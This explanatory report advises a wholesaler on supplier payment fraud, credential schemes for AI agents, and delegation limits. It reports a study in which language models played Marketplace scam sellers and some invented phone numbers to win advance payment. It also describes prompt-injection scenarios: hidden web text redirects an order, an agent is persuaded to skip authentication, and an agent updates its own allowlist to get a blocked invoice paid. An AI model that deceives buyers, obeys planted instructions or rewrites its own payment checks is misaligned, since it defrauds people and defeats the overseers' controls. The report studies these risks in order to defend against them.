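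A thief may explain a name mismatch, for example by saying that the account belongs to the mill's parent company. FICO's *Confirmation of Payee Might Not Stop Push Payment Fraud* points out that this is sometimes true. FICO, another seller of anti-fraud software, adds that a payer told to contact the recipient may call the thief by using the phone number on the false invoice. Name matching also fails if the thief registers a real company with a similar name and opens an account for it.

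**A waiting period** gives the real supplier time to object, but only if the supplier hears about the change. A wait of ten working days with no objection would have ended in mid-March, two weeks before the first payment to the thief. The wholesaler should therefore tell the mill about the request through at least one channel other than email, and keep the old account on the list until the wait ends. A mill that really has changed banks can usually leave its old account open for two weeks. AFP similarly advises companies to set standard payment times and look closely at any request for immediate payment.

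Two people should have to approve each edit, as the wholesaler's policy requires. The second approval adds little if both managers read the same forged letter, so they could each do a different check. For example, the purchasing manager could collect the documents while the finance manager makes the verification call without using any contact details from the request.

**Signed invoices** protect against a hijacked mailbox. During vetting, the supplier gives the wholesaler a public digital key and keeps the matching private key, which it uses to sign invoices and change requests. A thief can send email from the supplier's account but cannot produce the signature, unless the private key is on the same hijacked computer. A request to replace the key also needs a call-back, because otherwise the thief could substitute their own key. For small suppliers that won't manage keys, a passcode agreed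 in person or by phone is a simpler substitute. In AFP's survey, 42% of organisations used such passcodes for wire transfers.

### When the impostor is a language model

Impersonation takes work, because somebody has to answer questions and keep the story consistent. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (November 2026), Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, tested whether language models would do this work for a small fraud.

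Ten models played a seller offering free patio furniture on Facebook Marketplace. Their instructions were to get the buyer to pay a $70 delivery fee in advance, or half of it if the buyer hesitated, and to discourage the buyer from picking it up in person. This is a common scam in which the furniture never arrives. The instructions did not use the word "scam" or any trick to bypass the models' safety training. Each model played both seller and buyer, in 30 conversations for each of four kinds of buyer, from credulous to guarded.

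The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the seller's third or fourth turn. The guarded buyer would pay a stranger only after getting some sign of a person who could be found again, such as a full name or phone number:

| Model | Buyer paid in advance (of 120) | Guarded buyer paid in advance (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 15 |
| GLM 5.3 | 102 | 12 |
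| Kimi K3 | 99 | 19 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 92 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 0 |
| Muse Spark | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 |

Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM did best with the guarded buyer because they invented what it asked for. Their instructions contained no phone number or full name. Kimi made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations and DeepSeek did so in eight, and both received the money every time. In one of those eight, DeepSeek described the number in its private reasoning as "fabricated but consistent".

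Sonnet, GPT and Opus did not refuse the task but protected the guarded buyer by agreeing to take payment on delivery in nearly all of their conversations with it. Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations. In 133 conversations, the buyer still paid even though the seller had identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages.

The 61% figure does not predict how often a model could deceive a real company. Squire designed the buyers to be persuadable and told them they were in a simulation. Because each model played both sides, a high score may reflect a gullible buyer as much as a skilled seller. The instructions also never stated that the furniture did not exist, so some models may have believed they were playing a pushy but honest seller, although that belief would not excuse the invented phone numbers.

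The low cost is more worrying for the wholesaler. Running both sides of all the conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment obtained. At that price, a fraudster could write to all 240 suppliers and their customers and continue every conversation that got a reply. Some criminals already use AI. Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report* counts 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned it, with losses of $893 million across several kinds of fraud, including business email compromise.

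An agent that asks a supplier to prove its identity within the conversation may get a fluent but false answer. The wholesaler's agent should therefore not treat a name, phone number or reference given in a message as evidence of who sent it.

Agents can also ignore genuine warnings. Muse sometimes broke character to tell the buyer not to pay, and in several cases the buyer dismissed the warning as a prompt injection. One buyer ignored it and sent the money. A purchasing agent might similarly disregard a real message from the mill that its mailbox had been hacked. The wholesaler's mail system should send a person a copy of any supplier message that mentions fraud or bank details, regardless of how the agent interprets it.

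### Why the agent must not edit its own list

If the purchasing agent can write to the list, a thief only has to get the agent to "update the supplier record" once, and every later payment will pass the policy service's checks.

The agent could also make the change without intending to break a rule. Suppose the service blocks an altered invoice because its account number differs from the one on file. An agent whose task is to get the invoice paid may conclude that the record is out of date and update it. Asking the agent to confirm the change first would not help, because the agent would check with the same hijacked mailbox.

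An agent without direct access to the allowlist may still be able to change it. Some accounting programs copy bank details from incoming invoices into supplier records. If the allowlist is updated from those records every night, an agent that can upload invoices to the program can change the list. An agent could also change it through a browser in which the finance manager is still logged in.

When a supplier asks for a change, the agent can still open a request, attach the original message and point out anything odd, such as a new contact name or a sudden deadline. The request form should take the supplier's phone number from the existing entry, because a number filled in by the agent may come from a thief's email. The finance manager then calls that number and enters the new account number through a login that the agent cannot use.

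## Identifying another party's agent

The wholesaler can confirm new bank details by phone because it receives only about two such requests a month. Outside agents may send it hundreds of requests a day, many of them from firms it has never heard of, so its software has to identify the agents automatically. A know-your-agent (KYA) check does this by examining a digital credential that the other agent presents.

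Suppose a bakery subscribes to an AI agent from a software company and sends it to buy $900 of cake boxes from a wholesaler. The software company is the agent's operator, and the bakery is its principal. The wholesaler needs to know who both are, because the operator controls how the agent behaves and the bakery owes the money.

### One order, step by step

The credential uses the same kind of key pair as a signed invoice. The operator publishes the public key. The agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature, a string of characters that it attaches to a message. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the signed text since.

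A KYA check has four stages:

1. **Vetting.** A card network or another registrar checks the operator before the agent visits any seller. Visa gives each agent that passes its checks its own signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.
2. **Registration.** The registrar lists the public key in a directory that sellers can read.
3. **Signing.** The agent signs every request it sends to a seller.
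4. **Checking.** The wholesaler's software, or a security company it hires, checks the request before the selling agent reads it.

Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain how Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, does the checking for merchants under Visa's and Mastercard's schemes. Applied to the bakery's order, the main checks are:

| Part of the request | Example | What the software confirms |
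|---|---|---|
| Site and page | The wholesaler's order page | The agent signed the request for this page |
| Key ID | A code that identifies the public key | The directory lists the key |
| Created and expires | 10:00 and 11:00 | The current time falls between them |
| Nonce | A random string meant for one use | Nobody has used it recently |
| Tag | Browsing or paying | The tag fits what the agent is doing |
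| Signature | A longer string | It matches the signed parts of the request |

The nonce stops someone who has copied the request from sending it again. If everything matches, the wholesaler knows that a registered agent signed the request within the past hour, but not whether the bakery authorised the purchase. It may also accept a key that the operator has cancelled, because Cloudflare fetches a key only when it has no saved copy. The wholesaler also needs a signed mandate from the bakery and an up-to-date copy of the directory.

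Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) is a draft format for such mandates. When an agent buys alone, the mandate is part of a chain of three signatures:

| Who signs | What the signature confirms | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The card provider | A particular key belongs to the bakery's owner | About a year |
| The bakery's owner | The agent may spend up to $1,000 on boxes from the wholesaler | From 24 hours to 30 days |
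| The agent | The final order is for $900 of cake boxes | About five minutes |

Each of the first two records names the key that must sign the next one, so the wholesaler can trace the order back to the owner. If the agent tried to order $1,100 of boxes, the check would fail even if all three signatures were genuine. The agent signs one record for the wholesaler and another for the card network, with a matching code that ties the payment to the order. An owner who is present signs the exact purchase directly, as under AP2.

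Software can enforce the owner's limits on price, merchant and payee, but Mastercard treats details such as brand, colour and size as background information, so an order for boxes of the wrong size could pass.

### What the main schemes prove

Visa and Mastercard both build on **Web Bot Auth**, a method of signing web requests that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is still drafting. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September version, which identifies an agent by the web address where its operator publishes its keys. The operator can replace a key without changing the address, so a seller can recognise the same party for years.

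However, anyone with a website can publish a key. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), lets operators publish a card with their identity, purpose and expected rate of requests, but operators write these cards themselves.

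The basic signature also doesn't have to cover the contents of the message. An agent only has to sign the name of the site and details such as the time and key ID. Until the signature expires, a dishonest company that relays the traffic could attach it to a different order on the same site, such as one for 1,000 boxes instead of 100. The recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. The wholesaler can prevent this by asking agents to sign a nonce (a value used only once) and a digital fingerprint of the order, which the draft allows but doesn't require.

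**Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol** adds vetting of agents and requires a nonce. According to *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), each signature applies only to one page of one merchant's site, and only to either browsing or paying. With the customer's consent, the agent can also pass on their loyalty number or a reference to a saved card. Visa says merchants can use the signature to verify the customer's permission, but its *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells them to check the signature with the agent's public key. The merchant is therefore trusting a vetted agent's statement that the customer agreed. Verifiable Intent provides stronger evidence because the customer signs too.

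Visa announced the protocol in October 2025 as a way for merchants to recognise agents without overhauling their systems. Merchants may still need to test their settings, because the September Web Bot Auth draft requires one fixed tag and lets websites discard signatures with any other, while Visa's scheme uses separate tags for browsing and paying. Even the sample browsing request in Lohe and Allen's post has the fixed tag, so it would fail the checks listed in the same post.

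**Verifiable Intent** deals with the customer's authority, while a separate Mastercard scheme, Agent Pay, identifies the agent. Mastercard says in its announcement, *Verifiable Intent*, that the format is designed to work with other payment networks too. The specification is still at version 0.1 and leaves key management and disputes to others.

Ant International, a payments company that connects mobile wallets, has a third scheme, the **Agentic Mobile Protocol**. A seller that accepts these wallets should ask Ant whether the protocol verifies the operator, the customer, the customer's permission or all three.

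**ERC-8004** is a proposed standard for Ethereum, a public blockchain. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its three registries, which cover agents' identities, their reputations, and the results of checks on their work. A fraudster could register many agents and have them praise one another, so the wholesaler should give little weight to ratings from strangers. The standard is also at an early stage. Only two of the 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents are final, although developers already use some drafts.

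Gong expects trade between agents to begin in decentralised finance, where software can control a wallet without opening a bank account. In conventional finance, the agent's owner would have to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks before the agent could trade. A carton wholesaler that is paid by bank transfer and card has little reason to join a blockchain registry yet.

Some services, such as Shufti's, tie an agent to a verified person. *Binding Agent ID* proposes a more ambitious version in which the operator passes a biometric check, such as a face or fingerprint scan, and the user signs a permission that limits what the agent may do. Before relying on the permission, the other party checks its signature, expiry date and scope, and whether the user has revoked it. The system also produces a mathematical proof that the agent ran with its declared configuration and carried out its steps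 in the recorded order.

Websites could use a personal key to track someone, so Meunier and Major prefer keys that represent a company or role. The wholesaler's customers are companies, so it can usually accept a company key and confirm the customer's identity through their existing account.

In the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a common standard for communication between agents, an agent's server publishes an agent card, which describes the agent but is not a credential. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out that signing the card is optional, and so is authentication in general. A signature confirms who issued the card and that nobody has changed it, but the description may still be false. A card could also contain text designed to manipulate the model that reads it.

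The schemes prove different things:

| Scheme | Operator | Principal | Authority | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | It controls a particular web address | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa has approved its agent | Customer identifiers, if the customer shares them | A vetted agent's statement that it may browse or pay | Visa vetted the agent before approval |
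| Verifiable Intent | Its agent holds the key that the customer named | A card provider has issued the customer a credential | The order fits the customer's signed limits | This order only |
| ERC-8004 | It controls a particular blockchain account | Nothing | Nothing | Other parties' ratings and checks |
| *Binding Agent ID* | It passed a biometric check | A particular user signed the permission | The permission covers the task | The agent ran as declared |
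| Signed A2A card | It issued the card | Nothing | Nothing | Only its own description |

For a $900 order paid by card, the wholesaler could combine Visa's vetting with a mandate signed by the bakery. That would cover everything except the agent's conduct in future orders.

### The September framework and NIST

A seller would have to support several of these schemes to accept every agent, and Hsu and colleagues note that companies' own agent platforms increasingly issue more identifiers in different formats. Ant International, Mastercard and Visa want their joint KYA framework, announced in September 2026, to reduce this duplication. According to Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, the framework follows the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime model. The three companies are working through BuildFin.ai, a platform convened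 by the Monetary Authority of Singapore.

So far the framework is an agreement to cooperate. Neither Biometric Update nor The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports a specification, a timetable, certification requirements, or a rule on who pays when a certified agent places a bad order. Ant's chief innovation officer, Jiang-Ming Yang, hopes to use data on agents' behaviour and performance, which could eventually provide evidence of how an agent acts that a signature doesn't provide.

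The framework is for card networks, digital wallets and the platforms that use them. It would not identify a supplier's agent that sends the wholesaler an invoice for payment by bank transfer.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could produce a standard that does not depend on a payment company. Hsu and colleagues mention that NIST's cybersecurity centre has opened a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and that the agenda of its AI Agent Standards Initiative includes agent identity, security evaluation and interoperability. This work is still in progress, so the wholesaler should be as sceptical of an agent that advertises a "NIST-approved identity" as of a supplier with an "OFAC-approved" badge.

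### Stolen keys and borrowed names

A thief who copies an operator's private key can sign requests that look exactly like the agent's own. Under Web Bot Auth, the operator can respond only by removing the matching public key from its directory, and each seller learns of the removal when it next refreshes its saved copy. In the sample directory that Meunier and Major provide, a saved copy stays valid for 24 hours. If the wholesaler saved the directory at 11:50 on Monday and the operator removed the key at noon, the wholesaler could accept the thief's signatures until 11:50 on Tuesday.

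An outage might extend this period, since a seller must not discard its saved copy just because it cannot reach the directory. Meunier and Major argue that without this rule, one operator's outage would cancel its keys everywhere at once. They describe short signature lifetimes as the only control that acts faster than removing the key. Short lifetimes limit the reuse of a copied signature, but they do little against a thief who has the key and can make new signatures.

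The wholesaler can largely close this gap by fetching the directory again before it accepts each order. That would be slow for a website with millions of visits, but not for a firm that takes a few dozen orders a day. The bakery's signed limits help too. A thief with the agent's key could keep signing orders until the bakery's mandate expired, up to 30 days later, but only within the price and merchant limits.

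A fraudster may be able to impersonate the carton maker without stealing its key if the seller's software searches its saved keys only by ID. The fraudster would publish a key at their own web address, then use it to sign a request that names the carton maker's address. The software would find the fraudster's key, confirm the signature and credit the request to the carton maker. The carton maker could not detect this, because the software never visits the carton maker's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require software to confirm that the named address publishes the key.

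Unlike an online shop that sells to strangers, the wholesaler already knows its 240 suppliers. During vetting, it can ask each supplier for the web address where it publishes its agent's keys and put that address on the allowlist. The wholesaler then knows who is behind the signature without relying on a card network. A change to that web address needs a call-back, as a new bank account does. These checks would not protect the wholesaler if an intruder took over a supplier's website and published a new key there, which is another reason not to accept new bank details from an agent.

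### One operator, many agents

The software company that serves the bakery may serve thousands of other firms and sign all their requests with the same key. If the wholesaler blocks the key because one customer's agent caused trouble, it also blocks the company's other customers. If it approves the key, it admits every customer the company accepts. Meunier and Major recommend that operators use separate keys and directories for agents they want to tell apart, but each operator decides whether to do so.

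A dishonest operator can abandon an address with a bad record and publish keys at a new one, and Web Bot Auth isn't designed to stop this. Meunier and Major reply that the protocol is for honest clients that want sellers to recognise them. That is a reasonable aim, but it means sellers should not trust a new address merely because its signature is valid.

The wholesaler can avoid most of the problem by applying its limits to the customer instead of the agent. The bakery has one credit limit of $5,000, whether it sends one agent or ten. Visa's vetting and registration could make it harder for a banned operator to return, but a shell company might pass both under a new owner's name. The wholesaler would then have to rely only on its own checks of the customer.

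### Genuine agents that do the wrong thing

Suppose the bakery's agent, while comparing prices, opens a web page with hidden instructions to have the boxes delivered to a warehouse across town. The agent follows them and places the order with the wholesaler. Its operator is registered, its signature is valid, and the $900 order is within the bakery's mandate. The signature only confirms that the agent sent the order, regardless of what caused it to do so.

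Supporters of agent credentials can fairly answer that identity was never meant to guarantee good judgement. Hsu and colleagues would leave that to a separate reliability profile. A clear record also helps the bakery and the wholesaler settle who was at fault. The system in *Binding Agent ID* could prove which websites the agent communicated with, which could help an investigator find the page with the hidden text.

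That evidence arrives after the boxes have gone. The wholesaler's rule against letting outside agents change a delivery address would stop the order earlier, because the warehouse is not the address on the bakery's account. The bakery can also limit its own losses by giving its agent a narrow mandate. Hidden text can do much less damage if the agent may spend only $1,000 on boxes from one named seller than if it may spend $10,000 on anything.

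A key also stays valid when the operator replaces the agent's language model, so a year of good orders may no longer help the wholesaler predict how the agent will behave. *VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes an identity document that names the agent's model and tools and explains how to verify each. A counterparty could then check whether an output came from the declared agent.

This would reveal an undeclared switch to another company's model. It might miss an update released under the same model name, because the document would still point to the same service. Wholesalers cannot expect small customers to supply such proofs today. An easier measure is to ask operators to announce model changes, and to have a person review the first few orders after each change.

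### When agents agree to skip the check

A credential is useless if the agents can choose to skip it. A2A makes authentication optional, so a supplier's sales agent might write that its key directory is down for maintenance and suggest exchanging quotes without authentication until it is back. The purchasing agent is designed to finish its task, and both language models may treat the suggestion as reasonable.

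The wholesaler's software should therefore enforce the check before any message reaches the agent, and the agent should not be able to waive it. Under Meunier and Major's rule for a directory that is really offline, software that cannot connect the key to the address must not attribute the request to that address. The failure does not prove that the sender is dishonest, so the wholesaler can treat the sender as a stranger, who may quote prices but may not receive an order.

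A missing signature is also weak evidence. Most web requests are unsigned, and many of those come from people. A website can respond by asking for a signature, but requiring one from every visitor would turn away human customers.

### Refusing outside agents

A seller does not have to admit every agent that can identify itself. Meunier and Major leave that decision to each website. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's other defences against bots. This would be convenient for a shop that wants more sales, but the wholesaler would be letting two card networks decide which outside agents it deals with.

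The leading American case on refusing another party's agent is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that Comet entered accounts without identifying itself as an agent, even after Amazon objected. Perplexity argued that an assistant acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

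The court found that Amazon was likely to win when it granted the March 2026 injunction, but it did not finally decide the case. Perplexity appealed, and an appeals court can pause or overturn such an order, so a seller should check the ruling's current status before relying on it.

The dispute concerns password-protected accounts. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that collecting data from public web pages, by contrast, probably does not break the main US law against computer misuse. The wholesaler therefore has a stronger case for keeping agents out of customer accounts than for stopping them from reading its public price list.

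Refusing every agent would lose some honest customers, so the wholesaler could give outside agents more access as they provide more evidence:

| What a customer's agent presents | What it may do |
|---|---|
| No signature, or one that fails the check | Request a quote at list prices |
| A valid signature from an unknown operator | Request quotes more often |
| A valid signature and access to the customer's account | Place orders of up to $2,500, paid in advance |
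| All of this and a mandate that covers the order | Use the customer's approved credit |

An agent in the customer's own browser may still be mistaken for the customer, so the wholesaler should apply the same order limits to people as to agents and confirm any unusually large order through a phone number or email address already on file.

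## Agents that hire or instruct others

A counterparty limit covers the parties an agent deals with directly, but each of those may bring in others. A counterparty's agent can pass every identity check and then give the work to someone the wholesaler has never heard of. If each of the 240 approved suppliers used ten subcontractors, up to 2,400 more parties would help fill the wholesaler's orders. At $150 for each know-your-business (KYB) check, vetting them all would cost $360,000, or 6% of what the wholesaler spends on purchases.

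How well the limit holds depends on how the new party comes in:

| What happens | Who receives the wholesaler's money | Does the allowlist still work? |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent passes work to a sub-agent | Whoever the sub-agent pays | Yes, if the sub-agent can pay only through the policy service |
| An approved supplier subcontracts | The supplier | It controls the payment, but not who makes the goods |
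| An approved supplier's agent sends the purchasing agent to another firm | The other firm | Yes, if the software treats that firm as unlisted |
| The purchasing agent hires a person through a gig platform | Usually the platform | Only if the platform is off the list, or staff approve each hire |

### Authority that can only shrink

Suppose the finance manager lets the purchasing agent hire an outside sourcing agent for a rush order of cartons. If the purchasing agent shared its own login, the sourcing agent could order from all 240 suppliers. Instructions also lose detail as agents pass them on. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that each agent may summarise the task for the next one. The last agent may then have only a partial description of the task, and a credential that identifies the software but not the person it is working for.

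The usual technical answer is to let an agent pass on some of its authority but never more than it has. Every payee the delegate may pay must be one that its delegator may pay too, and the delegate's cap can't be higher than the delegator's. In the rush order, the sourcing agent hires a freight agent to arrange delivery:

| Agent | Whom it may pay | Cap for this job |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Carton maker, paper mill, tape maker, carrier | $5,000 |
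| Sourcing agent | Carton maker, carrier | $2,000 |
| Freight agent | Carrier | $300 |

If the sourcing agent tried to let the freight agent pay a second carrier, the software would reject the delegation before anyone requested a payment, because the sourcing agent isn't allowed to pay that carrier itself. *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the same rule to data. In its example, an agent that may send results only to the user and internal systems tries to create a sub-agent that may also send them to an outside web address, and the software refuses. When a delegate needs more authority, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires a new grant from an independent authority, which for a second carrier would be the finance manager.

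Each permission in such a chain is a token, a digital record signed by the agent that grants it. Before a payment, the software follows the signatures back from the freight agent to the wholesaler. *AgentCap* (2026) rechecks every link each time, so if the wholesaler cancels the sourcing agent's permission, the freight agent's stops working too. It also requires an explicit rule on which types of agent may delegate to which, and how many times. Many recent designs share these features, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the agreement as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

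### Why delegates must share one cap

Checking each delegate separately does not limit what they spend together. The sourcing agent, which has a $2,000 cap, could hire five helpers and give each a cap of $1,500. Every helper would pass the check, yet together they could spend $7,500. If each helper hired five more on the same terms, those 25 could spend another $37,500.

Several agents can safely hold permission to pay the same carton maker, because that adds no new payee. Money has to be divided. The full rule therefore has two parts:

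- The delegate's payees ⊆ the delegator's payees
- Cap 1 + cap 2 + … + cap *n* ≤ what the delegator has left to spend

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. To apply the second part, software subtracts each delegate's share from the delegator's balance. If the sourcing agent has $2,000 and gives the freight agent $300, it has $1,700 left. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, also charges every sub-agent's spending to its parent's budget, so a branch of agents cannot together spend more than the budget of the agent at its top. A person must sign before any sub-agent is created, and a parent agent can't approve its sub-agent's requests.

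Small programming errors can make the subtraction go wrong. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a tool for building systems of several agents, accepted negative amounts. A developer using it could have given the freight agent minus $300, which would have raised the sourcing agent's balance from $2,000 to $2,300. The next version fixed this. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets. It prevents a related error by having the compiler, which turns code into working software, reject any code that spends the same allowance twice.

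Delays are harder to handle. Suppose the freight agent stops responding, so the sourcing agent takes back the $300 and gives it to a replacement. If the first agent's payment was only delayed, both payments go through and the carriers receive $600. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that dividing the budget correctly does not prevent this. The software must keep the $300 reserved, as it does for any payment whose outcome is unknown.

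The wholesaler can avoid most of these problems by never letting a sub-agent hold money. If every sub-agent has to send its payment requests to the policy service, the service can apply the carton maker's $4,000 monthly cap to their combined total.

### Three designs and their tests

The Agent Identity Protocol is one of the few designs with published tests. Prakash (2026) presents it in *AIP* as a remedy for weak identity checks between agents, citing a scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to AI models. None of the servers required callers to authenticate. Under the protocol, a person or company signs the first block of a token, and that block sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and the number of times agents may delegate. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block with narrower limits and a stated purpose. In one example, a coordinating agent with $5.00 gives a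 research agent $0.50, and the research agent gives a short-lived helper $0.10.

Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, including expired tokens, altered tokens and attempts to use a tool that the delegator had not passed on. The protocol rejected all 600. An ordinary signed token blocked 400, but allowed every attempt to delegate too many times or without a stated purpose. This is weaker evidence than 600 trials may suggest, because a fixed software check tends to give the same answer each time and the protocol was built to stop these kinds of attack. All the tests ran on one machine.

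The protocol would not stop the five helpers from spending $7,500, because each budget caps a single token and Prakash leaves the running total to other software. Its simplest settings cover only tools, budgets, expiry and the number of delegations, so the wholesaler would have to write its own rule about payees. The protocol also does not prevent delegates from colluding or misusing authority they legitimately hold. The checks add little delay, taking about 2 milliseconds out of nearly 3 seconds in ten runs with a real language model.

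*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, covers more of the problem but tests none of its ideas. It proposes similar tokens, along with separate permissions that govern what a delegate may pass on. An agent that buys cartons well may still be a poor judge of other agents, so the paper suggests that the agent ask an outside verifier before it delegates.

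Tomašev and colleagues also consider how the wholesaler could supervise a freight agent it did not hire. The wholesaler may have no contract with the freight agent, and the sourcing agent may want to keep its suppliers secret. The researchers suggest that the sourcing agent should monitor the freight agent and send the wholesaler a signed report. The wholesaler would then be relying on the sourcing agent's checks, so they propose having a trusted third party certify the sourcing agent's monitoring.

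In a long chain of agents, it can become unclear who pays for a mistake. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. Software has no assets of its own, so in practice the sourcing agent's operator would have to accept that responsibility in a contract.

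The Authority Protocol offers the most restrictive option, which is to forbid further delegation. Blackburn and colleagues illustrate it with a purchasing agent that may pay only approved cloud vendors, up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month, and may not pass on its authority. This is a worked example, not a test result. A ban suits the wholesaler, which places only about 20 orders a day and gains little from long chains of agents. The sourcing agent can find cartons and recommend a seller, then leave the order to the purchasing agent.

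### When a supplier pays from its own account

Tokens control the wholesaler's money, data and systems, but not what a supplier does with money it has already earned. If the carton maker receives $1,200 and pays a print shop $500 from its own account, the wholesaler's software does not detect the second payment. The same is true when a sourcing firm charges a fixed price and pays its own helpers.

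The carton maker's monthly cap still limits the wholesaler's financial loss, whoever prints the boxes, but the wholesaler loses the benefit of its vetting. The print shop may do poor work, use forced labour or belong to someone under sanctions. It may also be the short-shipping carton seller that the wholesaler barred last year, which would then earn money from the wholesaler's orders again without appearing on any invoice.

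Clothing companies have long faced this problem. When the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,129 people, major brands whose clothes were made there said they had not placed orders with its factories. A few months earlier, a fire at the Tazreen Fashions factory had killed more than 100 workers. According to SOMO's *Hidden subcontracting in the garment industry*, two companies linked to Tazreen said other suppliers had sent work there without their permission.

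The best evidence of how common this is comes from a firm in Asia that connects clothing brands with factories. The firm kept a list of factories that had passed a building inspection, and buyers expected suppliers to tell them when they used a subcontractor. *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2021) covers 32,477 orders that 226 factories delivered between October 2013 and May 2014. Suppliers had sent 36.4% of the orders to unlisted factories without telling the buyer. They told buyers about a subcontractor only if it was on the list.

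Some factories never did this, others did it with every order, and a third group did it occasionally. Caro and colleagues found several patterns:

- A factory that had secretly subcontracted its previous order was 87% more likely to do so with the next one.
- A price 25% below the usual level raised the likelihood by 9%.
- The likelihood was 22% lower when the buyer was a well-known brand.
- Orders with longer delivery times were more likely to go to an unlisted factory.

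The price effect is small, but it matters for a purchasing agent because bargaining is part of its job. An agent that wins a large discount may be pushing the supplier to use a cheaper workshop, so the wholesaler should have someone ask how the supplier will fill any order priced far below normal.

These factors also make the practice fairly predictable. A simple statistical model correctly classified more than 82% of orders it had not seen before, though its accuracy fell to between 63% and 80% for suppliers with no recorded history. Always guessing that the supplier did the work itself would have been right for about 64% of the orders in the study.

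The study shows that the use of unapproved factories can be widespread despite an approved list, even soon after a disaster that drew attention to the problem. But the 36.4% figure comes from one firm's mass-market clothing orders, mostly for lesser-known North American brands, so it does not predict what carton makers do. An unlisted factory is also not necessarily unsafe.

### Putting the limit into the contract

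Since the wholesaler cannot control a supplier's own spending, it has to rely on the supplier's promises. It could add this clause to its contracts:

> The supplier will not let anyone else make, store or deliver our goods without our written consent. It will name each subcontractor and place of work before work begins, and will require each one to accept these same terms, including this sentence. We may inspect the records and premises of everyone involved. The supplier is responsible for its subcontractors' work as if it were its own.

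The requirement to pass the terms down matters because subcontractors hire their own subcontractors. Otherwise, the carton maker's print shop could hand the job to a third workshop without breaking any promise. The clause leaves out cleaners, accountants and others who never handle the goods, because asking for consent to all 2,400 parties would overwhelm the finance manager with requests.

A promise passed down the chain is hard to enforce. If the third workshop ruins the cartons, the wholesaler normally has a claim only against the carton maker, which has to recover the money from the print shop. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same chain of claims for AI agents. A large supplier may also refuse the clause, especially if the customer spends only $25,000 a year.

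Inspections don't fully solve the problem either. Caro and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Plambeck and Taylor in which more auditing can backfire. If a supplier can easily hide its subcontractors, stricter audits may lead it to put more effort into hiding them than into following the rules.

The clothing firm's way of collecting data suggests a better approach. Its staff checked the quality of every order and had to know where the goods were, so suppliers told them. The firm recorded the answers but did not punish anyone. The wholesaler could similarly ask for the place of production on every order confirmation, and have its software hold any order whose confirmation leaves the field blank or lists a new site. Hiding a subcontractor is a good reason to suspend a supplier, but when a supplier openly names a new one, the wholesaler should start by checking the subcontractor, because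 a supplier that loses its contract for an honest answer will lie next time.

Consent should depend on what the subcontractor does. For a workshop that prints $500 of boxes, a sanctions search and a look at the company register may be enough. A subcontractor that stores the wholesaler's goods or handles its customers' data should get a full KYB check.

### When an approved supplier's agent makes a referral

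When an approved supplier subcontracts, the wholesaler still pays that supplier, but a referral can change who gets paid. Suppose the carton maker's agent writes that the cartons are out of stock and that a sister company can fill the order at the same price. The offer may be honest, or it may come from an agent that a fraudster controls or that has followed instructions hidden in something it read.

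The purchasing agent can't reliably tell these apart, but it doesn't need to, because approving the carton maker doesn't let the carton maker approve anyone else. If it did, 240 suppliers recommending ten firms each could add another 2,400 firms to the list without KYB checks.

This is a version of what computer scientists call the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it into misusing it. The carton maker's agent can't spend the wholesaler's money, but the purchasing agent can. Tomašev and colleagues mention the problem as a reason to grant access to sensitive systems only for the task at hand and, where appropriate, with human approval. The wholesaler's software should base its decision on the firm's own records, whoever sent the request:

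| What the supplier's agent asks for | What the wholesaler should do |
|---|---|
| Buy from another company | Treat the company as unlisted and request only a quote |
| Pay another company for the supplier's goods | Hold the payment and run the checks for a new bank account |
| Send order details to a partner | Release them only to a listed partner that needs them |
| Connect to another agent or install a tool | Refuse until the finance manager approves it |
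| Pass a message to other suppliers | Refuse |

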